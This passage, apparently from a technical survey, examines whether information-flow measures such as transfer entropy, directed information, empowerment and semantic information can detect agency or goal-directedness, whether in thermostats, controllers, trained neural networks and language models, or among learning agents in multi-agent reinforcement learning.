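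But increasing one flow requires reducing the other only when the total is close to the limit. In the earlier two-way loop with 10% errors on both sides, each flow was 0.21 bits, so the total was less than half the maximum. If both partners instead toss a new coin at every odd step and repeat the other's last toss at every even step, both flows more than double, to half a bit per step each.

### The thermostat and the room

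A thermostat is a simple test of whether two-way flow is sufficient for agency. Suppose it reads "cold" or "warm" at each step and switches the heater on or off accordingly, but a faulty relay sometimes does the opposite. With the heater on, the next reading is warm nine times in ten, and with the heater off it is cold nine times in ten. Mathematically this is the earlier two-way loop with the digits inverted. In bits per step:

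| Relay errors | Actual flow, readings to switch | Actual flow, switch to readings | Potential plasticity | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |

The actual flows are those between the thermostat and the room as they run together. Potential plasticity is the flow there would be into the thermostat if the most informative possible environment replaced the room. Potential empowerment is the flow there would be into the room if the most informative possible controller replaced the thermostat.

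With a faulty relay, the thermostat is an agent on either reading of the conjecture, which some people may accept. But by the mirror result, the room then has positive plasticity and empowerment too. Whenever information flows both ways between two systems, the conjecture makes both of them agents. It identifies feedback loops, the second of the three claims distinguished at the start (influence, loop and goal), but it can't show which side of a loop has a goal, if either does.

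In the bottom row, the actual flow from switch to readings is zero if the relay is perfect, as it was for the sender who copied every arriving digit. A test based on actual flows would therefore count the system as an agent while the relay is faulty, but not once it is repaired. The test would also exclude any agent whose behaviour is deterministic, meaning that its history fixes its next action.

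Abel and colleagues also state the counterpart of this result, that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. In such an environment, the agent's past actions determine all its observations, so the observations add no information. A mouse that learns its way through an unchanging maze has zero plasticity by this measure, even if it changes course at every dead end. Abel and colleagues reply that the agent has nothing to react to, because such an environment could not have turned out otherwise. They also suggest measuring the flow of information into the agent's memory, since a forgetful agent can't work out its own observations in advance.

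Considering many possible mazes doesn't solve the problem by itself, because plasticity is computed for one environment at a time and is zero for each fixed maze. The mouse has positive plasticity only if the set of environments includes one that picks the maze at random.

### Responding to the wrong things, or in the wrong way

Large flows are no better as a sign of agency than small ones. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) derives a method for finding the policy with the most plasticity and tests it in a simulated grid with two rooms. In one room every action moves the agent to a random square, and in the other the agent controls where it moves. The plasticity-maximising policy crosses a bridge to the random room, where the agent's past actions are least useful for predicting its next observation.

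In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the policy ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Zero empowerment can also occur in other settings. Lucas and Precup prove that a deterministic policy can always achieve their maximum, and such a policy has no actual flow from actions to observations.

Neither paper recommends maximising plasticity alone. Lucas and Precup present their method as a step towards agents that balance plasticity, empowerment and reward. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) describes plasticity as the environment's pressure on the agent, which fits the noisy room better than describing it as learning.

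The flows also don't measure whether a response is correct. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, compare two controllers that receive a random binary challenge and must produce a matching response. Each has a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, an internal link that is wrong 5% of the time and an actuator that is wrong 10% of the time. The only difference is that the second controller reverses its decision before acting. The first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%, but no calculation from the three flows alone could tell them apart, because the links carry 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits in both controllers.

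LuValle and colleagues point out a further problem with averages. If influence runs only outwards in half of all situations and only inwards in the other half, the average flow is positive in both directions even though no situation contains a loop.

### A controller that cancels disturbances

Good control can also make the outward flow almost disappear, which casts doubt on whether two-way flow is necessary for agency. Suppose a controller has to keep some quantity at zero while a random disturbance of variance 1 pushes it away. The controller measures the disturbance and applies an almost exactly opposite action:

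action = −disturbance + error

outcome = disturbance + action = error

Let the disturbance and the error be independent and Gaussian, and let the error have a variance of 0.01. The variance of the action is then 1.01, and knowing the disturbance reduces it to 0.01, so disturbance and action share ½ log₂(1.01/0.01) = 3.3 bits. The action and the outcome have only the error in common. It makes up less than 1% of the action's variance, so they share ½ log₂ 1.01 = 0.007 bits. Better control widens the gap:

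| Error variance | Disturbance and action (bits) | Action and outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.007 |
| 0.0001 | 6.64 | 0.00007 |

This controller technically passes, because 0.007 bits is more than zero, and only a perfect one fails. But an analyst would need about 400 independent trials to distinguish 0.007 bits from chance at the 5% level, and nearly 40,000 for the value in the bottom row. Such a test for agency would be most likely to miss the most competent controllers.

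These figures apply when an observer records only actions and outcomes. If the observer also records the disturbance, the only remaining uncertainty about the outcome comes from the error in the action, and the flow from action to outcome becomes unlimited in this idealised example. Both results reflect the controller's mistakes, not its success in keeping the outcome near zero.

### Potential and actual flow

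Defenders of the conjecture can answer that empowerment measures potential flow. Suppose the controller stopped cancelling the disturbance and used its actions to send a message. If its intended actions had a variance of 1, with the same error of 0.01, someone who knew the disturbance could subtract it from the outcome and recover up to 3.3 bits per action. The controller has this empowerment even if it never uses it. The thermostat with a perfect relay likewise has an empowerment of 0.53 bits.

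This is a good answer to the controller example, and it agrees with what Klyubin and colleagues meant by empowerment. But potential empowerment is a property of the empty shell and the world around it, so it is a poor test of what the controller does. Suppose a machine presses a left button when it sees a red light and a right button when it sees a green one, but neither button does anything. A third button would change the light, but the machine never presses it. The machine has 1 bit of potential plasticity, and the third button gives it potential empowerment. Under the potential reading, the machine is therefore an agent, even though nothing it does affects anything it sees.

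The limit on the sum also applies only to actual flows between a particular agent and a particular environment. For the thermostat with a perfect relay, the two potential flows add up to 1.53 bits per step, above the limit of 1 bit. Abel and colleagues discuss both kinds of flow and choose between them by changing the set of agents or environments in the formula. Their conjecture doesn't specify which set to use, and whether a thermostat or a mouse in a maze counts as an agent depends on that choice. They call the conjecture a speculation and leave a full analysis to later work.

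### Where does the agent end?

Measuring either flow requires first drawing a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. In one experiment, LuValle and colleagues flipped single cells in a cellular automaton and tracked whether the changes crossed the edge of a chosen region. When they widened the region from 6 to 20 cells, the dominant direction of influence reversed from inward to outward. The cells inside the region followed a different rule from those outside, so widening it changed the system as well as the boundary. Even so, having more influence flow out than in was not a stable property of whatever was inside the region.

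Some researchers have looked for quantities that could help to locate the boundary. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, and separately Anil Seth, proposed measures of autonomy based on how far a system's own past helps to predict it:

autonomy = I(own past; own next state | past of the surroundings)

This measure of autonomy is transfer entropy with the two pasts exchanged, and Seth's version uses Granger's regressions. A thermostat with a perfect relay has zero autonomy because its last reading determines what it does. But a tub of water can score well. Suppose its temperature keeps 0.9 of its deviation from the average at each step and random draughts supply the rest. Its own past then provides 1.2 bits of information about its next temperature to an observer with no record of the draughts, but none to an observer with a complete record. Autonomy in this sense separates systems with inertia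 from systems that follow their input, and the result depends on how much of the surroundings the observer has recorded.

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), by David Krakauer, Bertschinger and others, takes a related approach to finding the boundary. According to *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), it treats individuals as collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future. A simple version of the idea can be applied to the thermostat with 10% relay errors. The switch's last state gives 0.32 bits about its next state, and the temperature reading's last state gives the same amount about its own next state. Together they give 0.53 bits about their joint next state, so the thermostat with its room is the better candidate for an individual. However, adding parts can never lower this figure, so a search that only maximised it would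 end with the whole world as one individual.

*Individuality from information and intervention* adds that if a pattern in a cellular automaton has produced two exact duplicates, their information content cannot be used to tell them apart. The paper therefore distinguishes individuals by intervening on the system and measuring how much information the resulting changes share. It grades each individual by the range of settings over which it stays separate from the others.

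### Information a system needs to survive

A boundary alone doesn't supply a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from the one goal that they think a system can have without an outsider assigning it, which is to go on existing. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs for this purpose. To test for it, an investigator would:

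1. Choose a system, an environment and a period of time.
2. Define a score for continued existence, which they call viability. Their usual choice is low entropy, meaning that the system stays within a small range of states.
3. Scramble the link between system and environment while leaving each otherwise as it was.
4. Compare viability at the end of the period with and without the scrambling.

Swapping rocks between fields makes no real difference to how many have crumbled a year later. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air are also much the same an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter will probably starve if somebody moves it to another forest, because its memory of the hiding places is useless there. Of the three, only the bird has information about its surroundings that helps keep it in existence.

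The value can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it, so scrambling its information would help the bacterium. Their test therefore distinguishes a right response from a wrong one, a difference that the information flows in LuValle and colleagues' two controllers could not show.

To measure semantic information, they scramble as much of a system's information about its environment as they can without hurting its chances of survival, then measure what is left. If a bird's memory holds 5 bits about the forest, but it would survive equally well with only the 3 bits that locate its food, it has 3 bits of semantic information and a semantic efficiency of 60%. They use mutual information for what a system has stored at the start and transfer entropy for what it picks up along the way. Transfer entropy lets them distinguish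 observation that a system uses to stay in existence from the correlations that build up whenever two physical systems interact.

The test improves on two-way flow because it connects the information to a consequence, but its result still depends on the boundary, the period and the range of starting conditions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing these to maximize semantic information, and think this might even allow a search for agents in a physical system. The test's notion of a goal is narrow because it covers only survival. Information about a room's temperature does not help a thermostat survive, and the measure would count a person's death for a cause as a failure even though the person was pursuing a goal. Low entropy is also a doubtful proxy for being alive, since a frozen animal varies less than a living one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other definitions of viability, but the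 researcher must then choose one.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator propose any goal and then measure how well it predicts behaviour. For each possible level of success, they construct the policy that reaches this level while being otherwise as random as possible. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, comes from the policy that predicts the observed actions best. It is the average of

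log₂ [ predicted probability of the action / probability under random choice ]

The earlier mouse heads for the cheese four times in five, and the best policy does the same, which gives 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

This score is high for the cancelling controller because the goal of keeping the outcome near zero predicts its actions very accurately, however little information the actions share with the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A reliable thermostat scores the full 1 bit per decision, which fits the 1943 view that it has a purpose. The room scores zero unless somebody can name an outcome that explains its behaviour as a choice, so the score can break the symmetry between agent and environment.

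On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. They chose this deliberately, because systematic failure is no more likely to be an accident than systematic success. LuValle and colleagues' two controllers would both score 0.71 bits for the decision they make from memory, and only the sign would show which controller was trying to match the challenge.

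The score can't be computed from a recording alone, because the investigator has to be able to run other policies in the environment. It also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards producing exactly the actions it produces, and a system may score low only because nobody measured what it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

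### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such a score describes the system itself. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. In another, two mice watch each other while they look for cheese. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, and the causal diagrams behind the score don't allow such cycles. Methods from game theory can remove the cycle, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

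The black hole example shows that some situations provide no evidence about goals, which MacDermott and colleagues already accept. There may still be a fact about the mouse's goals, since moving it to a different maze could provide evidence. The problem of the two mice arises partly from leaving out time. If each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment before, their circular dependence becomes a sequence of the kind that Marko and Massey analysed. It is still hard to predict a mouse that reasons about the other mouse's reasoning.

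Their question of whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese is harder to answer, because behaviour that fits one goal also fits slightly narrower or wider ones. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues supports this. In a small grid with a cliff, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy for each target. The score for the goal the policy was built for fell as the target grew, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they searched over many possible goals, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest squares and so fitted a narrower goal.

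Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to any account on which agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. This seems too strict, since speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame measure the same speed. Similarly, once an investigator has stated the boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, the score is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that it is a fact about the fit between a model and a system. If none of these choices is stated, the claim that something "is an agent" does not correspond to a definite score.

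### Necessary conditions

Some recent proposals claim less than the conjecture of Abel and colleagues and offer only conditions that an agent must meet. Kagan and colleagues sort systems by how they process their input. In the first class, the output follows the present input directly. In the second, it also depends on a memory of past inputs, but the rule stays fixed. In the third, the system's own output changes the rule:

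outputₜ = Tₜ(inputₜ) + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, outputₜ)

Here T is the rule that turns input into output, and G is the way that rule changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are. By their account, a network of living neurons belongs to this class, but a thermostat does not, even if it adjusts its own threshold.

The boundary between the classes depends on how someone describes the system, even though the condition was meant to avoid dependence on the observer. Because G is fixed, one can count T as part of the system's memory and describe the whole as a fixed rule with a larger memory, which would move it from the third class to the second. The paper's main examples are two versions of an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past. Fixed equations govern both, but the second version is in the third class because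 it also adjusts its own sensitivity. The paper also lists on/off thermostats under the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which likewise only switch on and off, under the second.

LuValle and colleagues prove a narrower condition for the matching task that their two controllers faced. If a controller gives the wrong response with probability ε, and ε is below one half, then each link in the chain from challenge to sensor, from sensor to action and from action to response must carry at least

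1 − h(ε) bits

where h is the entropy of a biased coin, as before. The controller that was right 78.8% of the time needed at least 0.25 bits on every link, and it had between 0.53 and 0.71. The proof assumes that nobody can predict the challenge, that no single response works for every challenge, and that the challenge has no other route to the response.

The cancelling controller doesn't contradict this theorem, because its task is to remove every trace of the disturbance from the outcome. It needs information about the disturbance to act, but it can succeed without any information passing from action to outcome. The amount of information that must flow, and the links it must flow along, therefore depend on the task, so an investigator has to specify the task before using a measured flow as evidence for or against a system's ability to perform it.

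## Can they find a goal-directed part inside a trained model?

Nobody appears to have located a goal-directed part of a trained model using directed information, transfer entropy or Granger causality. Researchers have used these and closely related measures for more modest purposes, such as finding which components act on which. In one respect a trained network is easier to study than a brain or a school of fish, because its owner can record every component without noise and repeat any run exactly. But the measures all depend on the order of events, and it isn't obvious what should count as time inside a network.

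### What plays the part of time

A neural network sends its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes new values, called activations, from those of the layer before, and one trip through all the layers is a forward pass. A language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates, and the new token then becomes part of its input. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, point out that a brain has its own natural time, while a transformer, the usual design for language models, allows several interpretations. An analyst has at least four options:

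| Time runs over | A positive value from A to B would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Across many inputs, A's activation helps predict that of B, higher up | Nothing flows back down, so there are no loops |
| Tokens | A's activity at one token helps predict B's at a later one | Influence within a forward pass looks instantaneous |
| Recurrent steps | A's state helps predict B's next state | Only some networks feed their state back into themselves |
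| Training steps | Changes in A during learning help predict later changes in B | A network that is learning is not stationary |

If an analyst treats layers as time steps, most components have no past of their own, since a unit in the tenth layer doesn't exist in the ninth. The analyst could instead follow a token's position, because a transformer keeps a running state for each position and every layer adds to it. This assumes that the position still represents the same token in later layers, which *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues is not defensible in the inner layers.

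If each token is treated as one time step, the measures can miss the most direct influences. Suppose an attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) in layer 3 is randomly active or inactive at each token, and a head in layer 10 copies it during the same forward pass. The two share 1 bit per token, but all of it is in the same-instant term, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions. The analyst knows that layer 3 runs before layer 10, and can fix this by counting layers as well as tokens as time steps.

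A high layer can affect a lower layer only through the token the model generates, which the lower layer reads on the next pass. This creates a loop between every component that affects the choice of token and every component that reads it. Two-way flow therefore can't single out one part of the model as an agent, even if we accept it as a sign of agency.

### Determinism and duplicates

A trained network's computations are normally deterministic. As Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) note in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, the randomness these measures require therefore has to come from the inputs. A language model may also choose its tokens partly at random, but each chosen token then becomes an input, and every activation is still a fixed function of the tokens so far.

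This makes common causes unusually hard to handle. If one head responds to a question mark immediately and another responds one token later, the first helps predict the second without affecting it. Conditioning on all the tokens so far would remove this false link, but it would also remove every real one, because no activation is uncertain once the tokens are known. The analyst has to condition on part of the text, and the result depends on which part.

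Determinism can also inflate the values when activations are continuous. If an analyst knows all but one of a unit's inputs, learning the last one fixes the unit's activation exactly, which in principle provides an unlimited number of bits. Any finite figure then reflects how finely the analyst rounded the numbers.

Duplicated information can also make these measures misleading. Suppose heads A and B always carry the same bit and C copies A. Measured in pairs, A and B each appear to send 1 bit to C, but each appears to send nothing once the measure conditions on the other. Neither result shows that changing A would change C while changing B would not.

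Transformers produce such duplicates by design. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) explain in *InfoFlow* that a token's original information stays accessible in the running state after an attention layer adds to that state. In small trained transformers, they could also recover the token each head attended to most from this state. Because so much is carried forward, a position's own past already predicts much of its next state, so any other source can add little to the prediction.

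The statistics also change over the course of a text. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of internal states in a small Llama model from 262,144 sentences. Within each layer, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which happened later in deeper layers. Pooling data from the fifth and five-hundredth tokens would therefore mix different processes.

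### Evolved digital brains

The closest test with a known answer used far simpler networks. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, evolved digital brains of 16 on/off neurons connected by two-input logic gates. One task was to tell from two light sensors whether something was moving one way, the other way or neither. The other was to tell which of five directions a sound came from, using the difference in its arrival time at two ears. Out of 100 evolutionary runs per task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound localiser.

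Tehrani-Saleh and Adami first calculated how much information transfer entropy would miss because of the gates' logic alone. Analysing inputs and outputs in pairs misses the whole bit from an exclusive-or gate, as described earlier, but it also misses part of the information from ordinary gates such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With random inputs, an AND gate's output has 0.81 bits of entropy and each input alone provides 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits unaccounted for. Over the gates that each circuit needed, transfer entropy would account for 3.31 bits and miss at least 1.33 in the average motion detector. In the average sound localiser, it would account for 3.95 bits and miss at least 2.39.

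They then recorded every neuron while the brains performed their tasks, calculated transfer entropy for every pair, and compared the results with a map of true influences that they had worked out from the wiring and logic:

| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| True links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Absent links reported as present | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| True links found per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
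| False links per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

Of the links that the analysis reported, only 46% were real for motion detection and 38% for sound localisation. Most pairs of neurons have no link, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false links. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's possible influence on itself, and the average motion detector had only about 19 true links. Some of the reported links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that acted on it, which can happen when a repeating signal creates accidental correlations.

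The conditions were much better than in real neuroscience experiments. The neurons had no noise, the researchers recorded all of them and knew that one step of history was enough, and the recordings covered every possible sensory input. But the analysis was crude. The researchers counted any transfer entropy above zero as a link, and a higher threshold would have removed some false links but also some true ones. They also analyzed neurons in pairs, so a search that conditions on other neurons, like the one in IDTxl, might have done better.

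These are tiny logic circuits from 2019, and a result for 16 neurons doesn't translate into an error rate for a language model. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami asked only which neuron acts on which, and weren't looking for goals. Someone looking for a goal-directed part would first need a good way to identify those connections.

### Following information about a goal

Even a correct map of influences wouldn't show what information each influence carries. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* makes this objection to Granger causality and directed information. It matters particularly for goals, because a part that steers a model towards some outcome presumably has to carry information about that outcome, unlike a part that tracks punctuation.

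The paper's alternative, introduced earlier, is to track a specific message M. A link carries the message if

I(M; signal on the link | signals on some set of other links) > 0

for at least one set of links at the same moment, including the empty set. It may seem simpler to condition on all the other links at once, but duplicates defeat that. Suppose a network sends the random key K and the combination M ⊕ K from the earlier example twice each. Given all the other signals, each signal is redundant, so every link appears to carry nothing, although the receiver can recover M completely. Trying every set avoids this mistake.

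Under this definition, the part that generates the random key counts as a source of information about M, although M never reached it. The paper calls such parts orphans. It accepts this odd consequence because K and M ⊕ K are statistically interchangeable, so no measure based purely on observation could attribute information about M to one and not the other.

An experimenter could apply this method to the language model in a maze that Arghal and colleagues studied by moving the goal square at random between runs and tracking information about the square's position. This would show which parts of the model represent the goal, but not that those parts pursue it, because a part that only helps the model describe the maze would carry the same information. The method might also pick up orphans that have nothing to do with the goal.

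### Choosing what to prune

Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether message-specific flow can predict the effect of an intervention. They trained small networks to classify people from biased data and followed two messages, the correct answer and a protected attribute such as sex. For each unit, they took the largest value that any set of other units in the layer produced:

flow through unit = max over sets S of I(M; unit | S)

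flow along connection = |weight| × flow through unit

They estimated the information by training a separate classifier to guess M from the activations. If M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the classifier is right with probability a, the activations contain at least 1 − h(a) bits about M. For example, 90% accuracy means at least 0.53 bits. The conditional values are less reliable because each is the difference between two lower bounds, which isn't itself a lower bound.

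They then removed connections one at a time. In 100 networks trained on synthetic data, each with one hidden layer of three units, removing a connection tended to reduce bias more when the connection had more flow about the protected attribute. The same was true of networks trained on US census records, which the researchers had altered to strengthen the link between sex and income. When they gradually weakened the connections or units with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow, bias on the synthetic data fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2 points.

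This is evidence that observation can guide intervention, though individual predictions were often poor. Some of the success may come from the size of the weights, since removing a large weight has a bigger effect whatever information it carries. Venkatesh and colleagues give two reasons why the information flow through a unit may not match the effect of intervening on it. The unit may contain plenty of information about sex but have no outgoing connections that matter, or it may contain none but control whether another unit's information gets through.

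The method also worked less well on a larger network, which had five hidden layers of six units and was trained on images of handwritten digits. In that network, information flow along single connections correlated only weakly with the effect of removing them. The calculation doesn't scale either, because for each unit it has to try every set of other units in the layer. There are four such sets in a layer of three units and more than two billion in a layer of 32 attention heads.

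*Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making* (Mahon and Venkatesh, 2023) reports a similar success with recurrent networks, whose steps provide a natural time order. The study followed several messages through a network trained to use context in choosing a response. The flows revealed specialised units and predicted how interventions would change the network's behaviour. Such a network is closer to having a goal than one that sorts census records, but the study traced how information reached a decision and did not identify a goal-directed part.

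### Parts that change during training

Treating training steps as time, researchers can use transfer entropy to test whether changes in one part of a network help predict later changes in another. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025) studies this during grokking, when a model that already fits its training examples suddenly gets better at new ones. The model was a tensor network, a chain of linked tables of numbers that physicists devised for quantum systems. It learned to tell dresses, sneakers and bags apart in 6 × 6 pixel images. Each class had its own "mask" of learned values, and the researchers calculated transfer entropy between masks over successive rounds of training.

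The clearest result was the transfer entropy from the sneaker mask to the dress mask. Pomarico and colleagues conclude that learning about sneakers drove learning about dresses, but the evidence is weak. They compared the transfer entropy with that of a second model, which had failed to generalise from satellite images of farmland, rather than with surrogate data. Across six directions and ten delays, the largest gap between the models was 1.5 standard deviations. It rose to 2.8 when they included only the features with the strongest learned values.

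A common cause is also an obvious explanation. The same algorithm updated both masks, using the same images, to reduce the same overall error. Sneakers were easier to recognise, so their mask took shape a few rounds earlier, and an earlier curve can easily help predict a later one of similar shape. A direct test would be to freeze the sneaker mask and check whether the dress mask still develops.

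### Language models as channels

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) proposes Massey's directed information as the natural measure of how language models generate text. Bai treats a model as a channel with memory and feedback, since each output token returns as input, and uses directed information to formulate theoretical trade-offs for the initial training on text and for later training by reward. Bai also equates next-token prediction with Granger causality, and argues that models cannot reason about interventions in Pearl's sense.

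The mathematics suits language models well because a model computes the probability of each token given everything before it, and Kramer's causally conditioned probability is made up of factors of this kind. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to estimate transfer entropy between people in an online discussion, by comparing how well the model predicts one person's words with and without another's posts. In Bai's proposal the model is itself the object of study, but it is the whole channel, so a value for the channel can't locate a part inside it.

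Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues come closer to locating parts, though with a different measure. They had several open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, write 100-token answers to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to imagining life under water. At each token they recorded the size of every attention head's output. They then estimated how much synergy (information carried only jointly) and redundancy persisted from one token to the next for each pair of heads.

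Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually in the one model whose intermediate versions the researchers examined. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' outputs more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning confined to the more synergistic half of the heads gave larger gains than training the other half, but ordinary training on worked examples showed no such difference.

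This is good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but it is less clear that they matter *because* of synergy. Synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers, so comparing them with heads chosen at random from the whole model doesn't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. The recordings also left out the direction of each head's output, so two opposite outputs of the same strength would look identical. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the study covers synergy only between pairs. A full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, and a large model has hundreds of heads.

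Researchers also haven't settled what synergy indicates about learning. In the experiment on grokking, the three output scores moved from synergy to redundancy as the model began to generalise, and Pomarico and colleagues took lasting synergy as a sign of failure. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take synergy as a sign of competence. The two studies measured different variables over different kinds of time, so they may both be right about their own models. But a high synergy value alone doesn't show that a part is doing something sophisticated. Nor does it show that the part is pursuing a goal, since a head that helps to add two numbers also has to combine information.

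### Changing activations directly

The owner of a trained model can run the same input twice, change one activation the second time, and see exactly what difference it makes. Neuroscientists often can't alter a brain that safely or precisely, so they rely on recordings. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami did something similar to changing an activation when they removed logic gates one by one. They found that, on average, a motion detector needed 5.2 of its 7.9 gates and a sound localiser needed 7.1 of its 9.1. They didn't have to estimate information to find this.

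*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention weights, which show which tokens a head attends to, to suggest hypotheses that researchers must then confirm with interventions, such as disabling a head. It seems right to use transfer entropy, another observational measure, in the same way. It may be most useful where there are too many possible interventions to try. In a model with 1,000 heads, disabling each head separately takes 1,000 tests, but disabling every pair takes about 500,000 and every group of three about 166 million. These combinations matter because disabling only one of two duplicate heads may change nothing.

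An experimenter looking for goals can also make a more specific intervention than switching off part of the model. Suppose the model's goal in the maze is on the left in one run and on the right in another. The experimenter could copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the model then heads left, that activation helps to control where it goes. But the activation might encode only "turn left", so the experimenter would also need to block the usual route. If the same activation now sends the model round the obstacle to the left-hand square, it encodes a destination and not just a movement. The experimenter could use a log of activity from ordinary runs to help choose which activation to copy, but would still need to run the test.

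## Can they show who influences whom among AI agents, and reveal hidden feedback loops?

An AI agent's behaviour changes while it learns, so recordings of that behaviour are non-stationary. This violates an assumption behind both transfer entropy and the surrogate tests that analysts use to rule out chance. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect by running such a test on pairs of learning agents that had never interacted.

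### Agents that never met

The agents learned by trial and error in one of two repeated games. In a social dilemma, each agent chose whether to cooperate for the good of the group. In a coordination game, agents advanced along a corridor, and the payoff depended on how many arrived together. To explore, each agent began by choosing all its moves at random. The share of random moves then fell, reaching a floor of 2% at about round 7,800 of 12,000.

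Papadopoulos and Psannis paired agents from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other. They calculated the transfer entropy between the agents' moves with one step of history, and compared it with 200 surrogates made by shuffling the source's moves. A sound test at the 5% level should find influence in about 5% of such pairs. Over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, this test found influence in all 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% of pairs in the coordination game.

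For example, suppose two unconnected agents both play 0 or 1 at random in the first half of a run and always play 0 in the second half. When the target has just played 0, it plays 1 next about one time in six. If the source has also just played 0, the chance falls to one in ten, because the run is probably in its second half. If the source has just played 1, the run must still be in its first half, and the chance rises to one in two. The source's moves therefore give partial information about which half the run is in, and the transfer entropy is 0.07 bits. Shuffling those moves over the whole run removes this information, so the surrogates all come out near zero and the measured value looks highly significant.

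The source's moves really do help an observer who doesn't know the time, but neither agent affects the other.

Several checks support this explanation. Windows of equal length gave 99.5% false positives early in the social dilemma and 3.05% late in it, so sample size wasn't the cause. Random binary sequences, generated without agents or a game, showed the same problem when the probability of a 1 declined over time. When that probability stayed constant at the same average, only 5.8% of pairs were false positives. The false positive rate among agents stayed at 100% even when they started at different exploration rates or each had its own rate of decline. With exploration fixed at 2% from the start, it was still 23.5%, probably because learning itself changes how agents behave.

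Ignoring small values doesn't solve the problem. The false values had a median of 0.012 bits, and a threshold high enough to remove them all would also have removed 21.7% of the real links among agents that did play together. Conditioning on the moves of one or two other agents didn't help.

### Remedies for drifting behaviour

The simplest remedy is to drop the first 8,000 rounds, after which exploration no longer declines. An analyst can also keep all the data and change the surrogates, either by shifting the source's whole series in time or by shuffling its moves only within blocks of training time. Papadopoulos and Psannis used 32 blocks of 375 rounds. They also tried conditioning the transfer entropy on the block, as well as shuffling within it. The table shows the false positives for each method, which should be about 5%:

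| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | not tested | 99.95% |
| Shift the source in time | 100% | not tested | 98.2% |
| Drop the early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on the block and shuffle within it | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Time shifts fail for the same reason as shuffling the whole run, because shifted moves also give the wrong information about how far the run has progressed. Shuffling within blocks keeps every move within 375 rounds of its true place. The surrogates then contain the same rough timing information as the original data, so this information no longer makes the original stand out.

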